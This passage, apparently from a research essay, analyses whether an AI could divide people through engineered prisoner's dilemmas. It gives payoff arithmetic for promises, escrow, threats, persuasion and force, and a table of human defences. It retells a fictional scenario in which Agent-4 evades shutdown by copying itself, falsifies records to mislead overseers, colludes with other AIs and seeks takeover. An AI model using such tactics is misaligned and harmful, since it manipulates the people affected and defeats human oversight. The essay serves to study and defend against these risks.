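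People disagree about whether present systems have goals in this sense. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests treating an AI as wanting something if getting it would change how the AI behaves, whether or not the AI feels anything. Researchers can test for wants of this kind, but the results are hard to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection on to Fish, who works on AI welfare. If an AI's aims are this unclear when it is offered help pursuing them, they will be harder to find when it has a reason to hide them.

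Developers often look for hostile behaviour by placing a model in a high-stakes situation without telling it that the situation is invented. If the model threatens someone, the test shows that it can use a threat to pursue a goal, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. If the scenario gives the model a goal and blocks every harmless way to reach it, a threat may be the only way left. The model may also suspect a test and behave as it thinks the testers expect.

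This objection has limits, because real situations may also leave an AI with few options. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. A narrow test also shows whether a model will refuse to make threats at all. But threatening one person is still far from building a dilemma. Better evidence for the second premise would come from a test that gives the AI at least two human targets and a harmless way to reach its goal, then checks whether it still chooses to turn the targets against each other.

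The most detailed account of an AI with such a motive is fictional. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI called Agent-4 has goals that conflict with those of its American developer. After the United States shuts it down, it spreads copies of itself and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It offers to help them keep up with the United States, and warns that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. It does this to gain computing power, allies and a better bargaining position.

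The scenario contains no payoff table, but the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs fit it. A country gets 5 if it alone uses Agent-4, 3 if no country does, 1 if every country does and 0 if it alone refuses. Using Agent-4 is then the dominant choice, although all the countries would be safer if they all refused. With other payoffs, the scenario could be a stag hunt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the story's rapid upheaval and closing treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says that similar things happen quite often in the crisis exercises his group runs. Those exercises depend on what the participants believe about AI, so they are weak evidence of what goals a real system would have.

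### Promises from an AI

The promise that traps two people can cost the AI nothing if both believe it and respond as the AI intends. But people then never see the AI pay, so the better the scheme works, the less evidence they have that the AI keeps its word. The AI could build a record by deliberately making some offers that it expects to pay for, but the scheme would then no longer be free.

A good record might not persuade people either. The selfish trustee repaid investors generously in the early rounds because this led them to send more. Someone who saw only those rounds could not have told it apart from a fair partner. People would have the same doubt about any AI they suspect of deception, and each lie they discovered would make its later promises harder to believe.

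Reputation can still give an AI a reason to pay. Suppose it makes the hold-out offer to a new pair of people every month and earns 2 whenever both give in. This month only one person gives in, so the AI owes 10. If it pays, the scheme continues, and if it doesn't, nobody believes it again. If *d* is again the weight on the next round, here a month later, paying is worthwhile if:

2*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 10

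So *d* has to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. An AI might be patient enough for this, but its developer could retrain or replace it. If the chance of this happening before the next offer is above one in six, even a perfectly patient AI would do better to keep the 10, so people who know this should doubt its promise.

Reputation also has to belong to somebody. A company keeps its name and its debts when its staff change, but it is less clear who or what an AI's promise binds. Transformer notes that when people make a deal with an AI in one chat, the deal might not bind other copies of the same model. Similarly, somebody who accepts an offer from one copy can't be sure that another copy will honor it.

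Assets would help more than reputation. If the AI puts 10 into escrow, where an independent party holds the money until the outcome is known, one pair of targets no longer has to trust it. Backing offers to many pairs with the same money would be less convincing, even if the AI expects to keep it. If the AI makes the offer to 1,000 pairs with only 500 in reserve, it can pay every claim only if no more than 50 pairs split. If 26% split, as in Flood and Dresher's experiment, it will owe 2,600 and can pay fewer than one in five claims. Someone who expects the other person to hold out needs to be more than 90% sure of payment, so people who understood the AI's finances would turn the offer down.

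A smart contract could replace the escrow holder, but it has to detect what people did, which is easy if they make their choices on a blockchain. Detection is much harder if the AI wants to reward a company for leaving a system unmonitored, because somebody has to check and report whether the company did so. The AI must then find a willing inspector whom the company trusts. A court could do this job if the law let it enforce such contracts.

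Threats raise a different problem because they work only if people believe that the AI can hurt them and that it will do so even when this no longer benefits it. Control over something they already depend on, such as the software that runs a hospital, would convince them that it can. They would still doubt that it will, unless the AI had committed itself in advance or expected to need its reputation again.

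Agent-4's offer in the scenario avoids most of these problems. Its help is useful straight away, so a government can test it before giving much in return. Its warning is a prediction of what other countries will do, not a threat that Agent-4 has to carry out. An AI could therefore build a dilemma by giving each of several rivals a real advantage over the rest, without asking anyone to trust a large promise. The premise that people will believe an AI is doubtful when it promises large future payments, but much more plausible when it delivers services in advance.

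### What people can do together

Two people who could make a binding agreement would escape most of the dilemmas described so far. The AI-run experiments provide little evidence about this defence. Koster and colleagues review earlier experiments in which groups cooperated more when they could talk, vote to exclude free riders or sign contracts on minimum contributions. They left such tools out of their own shared-pool game to find out what a central planner could do without them. An AI might achieve less if the people it faced had those tools.

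The defences from earlier examples work in different ways, and each has its own weakness:

| Defence | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Talking beforehand | Lets people trust each other in a stag hunt | Defection is already dominant, or the AI offers people different terms |
| A binding agreement with fines | Makes defection worse than cooperation | People can't enforce it, or the AI pays their fines |
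| Secret choices | Stops the AI from rewarding defectors | The AI can work out the choices from the result or by surveillance |
| Refusing to enforce the AI's contracts | Makes its promises harder to believe | The AI pays in advance or uses software that courts can't stop |
| Insurance from a third party | Protects anyone who holds out alone | The insurer runs out of money, or the AI outbids it |
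| A right to leave | Lets people avoid both cooperating and defecting | People depend on what they would have to leave |
| Advice from another AI | Reveals the trap and helps people coordinate | The adviser is mistaken, dishonest or has its own aims |

People often need only one defence to work, while the AI has to get past all of them, so the targets have an advantage if they recognise the danger in time. But an AI that knows which defences a group lacks can choose a dilemma that those defences would have prevented. Criminal suspects can't enforce a pact of silence, competing firms may worry that a joint refusal would break competition law, and governments have no higher court to enforce their agreements. Leniency programmes for cartels work partly because courts won't enforce the agreement that would protect the firms.

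Large groups are harder to organise than pairs, and some of their members may gain from the AI's offer. Some people refuse unfair terms even when refusing leaves them worse off, which helps a group even if its members have made no agreement. However, the extortion experiments suggest that this resistance can fade when people face a machine.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4 and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors check their data centres. With the payoffs above, the trade penalty would work like the earlier fine, making refusal dominant if it were above 2. A reward above 2 for refusing would have the same effect, but the United States would have to give it to every country that complied.

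In the story, close allies accept the American offer, but more than a dozen other countries don't, because they see the shared computing power as another form of dependence on the United States. A penalty or reward that is large enough in theory can therefore fail if people distrust whoever offers it. The same would be true of a company that claimed to be protecting its rivals from an AI.

People could also ask other AIs for advice. An adviser might notice that two offers form a trap, draft an agreement for both targets and hold their deposits. Suppose each of two people has an adviser that independently has an 80% chance of spotting the trap. Both people get a warning 64% of the time if each relies on their own adviser, and 96% of the time if the advisers share what they find. Advisers with the same training might miss the same traps, though, in which case sharing would add little.

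A warning alone wouldn't be enough where defection is already dominant. The advisers would also have to help people make an agreement that each could trust. One adviser serving everyone could do this easily, but its owner would then have great power over all of them.

In the scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and a more trustworthy AI, Elara-3, examine each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be sure which to believe. Later, Elara-3 negotiates a secret division of outer space with Agent-4 and a Chinese AI. Elara-3 tells the White House about the deal, but the AIs advising other governments don't tell those governments. A rival AI may protect the people it works for by making a deal that leaves others worse off.

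The premise that people couldn't agree among themselves is therefore weak for a small group whose members know one another, have access to courts and recognize the dilemma before it takes effect. It is stronger for groups that are large or whose members distrust one another, especially if the law stops them from making the agreement they need.

### Other ways to get the same result

Even an AI that could build a dilemma might have better options. Suppose it gains 20 if both people in the hold-out game give in. It promises 10 to anyone who gives in alone. Say this works 60% of the time, and in the other cases only one person gives in and the AI has to pay. It then expects to gain 60% of 20 minus 40% of 10, which is 8. The table shows how well other methods would have to work to be as good:

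| Method | Chance of success | Loss if it fails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that creates a dilemma | 60% | 10 | 8 |
| Persuasion | 40% | 0 | 8 |
| Force | 90% | 100 | 8 |

The AI could also pay each person just over 9 to give in, whatever the other did. That would work on anyone who cared only about the payoffs, but it would leave the AI with less than 2. The dilemma costs the AI much less than these payments would, and the difference grows with the size of the group. With 1,000 people on the same terms, the AI would have to pay more than 9,000.

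Persuasion is a more serious alternative. It requires no assets, no contract and no way to observe people's choices, and the AI can keep trying. With these numbers, the AI would choose persuasion over the promise if it could convince both people more than 40% of the time. It could also combine the two methods by persuading each person that the other is about to give in.

The proto.life article describes a small early test of steering people through conversation. In a game called Adversarial Taboo, a program tried to make people say a particular word, while they tried to guess the word without saying it by accident. The program only repeated comments from Reddit, an online discussion site, that had led other users to say the word. It won 46% of games against people, lost 10% and drew the rest. Making someone say a word is much easier than making them act against their own interests, so the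 result doesn't show whether persuasion would pass the 40% mark. But the program was far simpler than a modern language model.

A promise that creates a dilemma is also easy to notice. The AI has to tell people what it will pay and for what, and they can compare offers or show them to the authorities. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance that somebody finds out and shuts the AI down, which it counts as a further loss of 100. The expected gain of 8 then becomes an expected loss of 2. Persuasion is risky too, but people may find it harder to recognize a manipulative argument, which can look like ordinary advice.

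Changing who deals with whom may be even less visible. The AI that McKee's team built recommended links, as social networks already do, and never paid anyone or set a payoff. An AI in a similar position could weaken a group by keeping apart the people most likely to organise resistance. The remaining members might never face a prisoner's dilemma, because they would have no joint plan to betray.

How these options compare depends on the AI's power. A weak AI can't make credible promises or punish people who refuse. A very powerful one may not need the scheme, because it could use force with more than a 90% chance of success or do without whatever people could withhold. Even if it still wanted something from people, as in the models by Thompson and by Salib and Goldstein, it might tax them or trade with them instead. The danger is therefore greatest between these extremes, when an AI has money,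 influence or useful services to offer but people could still stop it by acting together.

In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 is in this middle range. It estimates only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. It gives countries military help, spreads stories that make them distrust the United States, and works with criminals whose attacks make governments more willing to accept its protection. The dilemma among countries is useful to it, but is only one of several tools. When a large war looks unlikely and a bargain looks better, it makes a deal with Elara-3 instead.

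The fifth premise is the weakest. An AI that understood people well enough to design a dilemma could probably use that understanding to persuade them, and one with enough assets to make its promises believable could use those assets for ordinary trade. A dilemma has a clear advantage only when the AI needs many people to give in, can't persuade them or afford to pay them all, and expects them to have trouble organising. The second premise is also uncertain, but it assumes less, because an AI that didn't wish to harm people could still have a reason to divide them.

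An experiment could test several of the premises together. Researchers would reward an AI when people in a group defect on one another, and let it choose among promises, persuasion, direct payments and doing nothing. The groups would play for real money, and only some would be able to talk, sign agreements, leave or consult another AI. The results would show how often the AI chose to build a dilemma, whether people believed its promises, and which of these defences worked. The experiments with people described here leave those questions open, because the AIs that managed groups were trying to help them, and the one that exploited people dealt with them one at a time.
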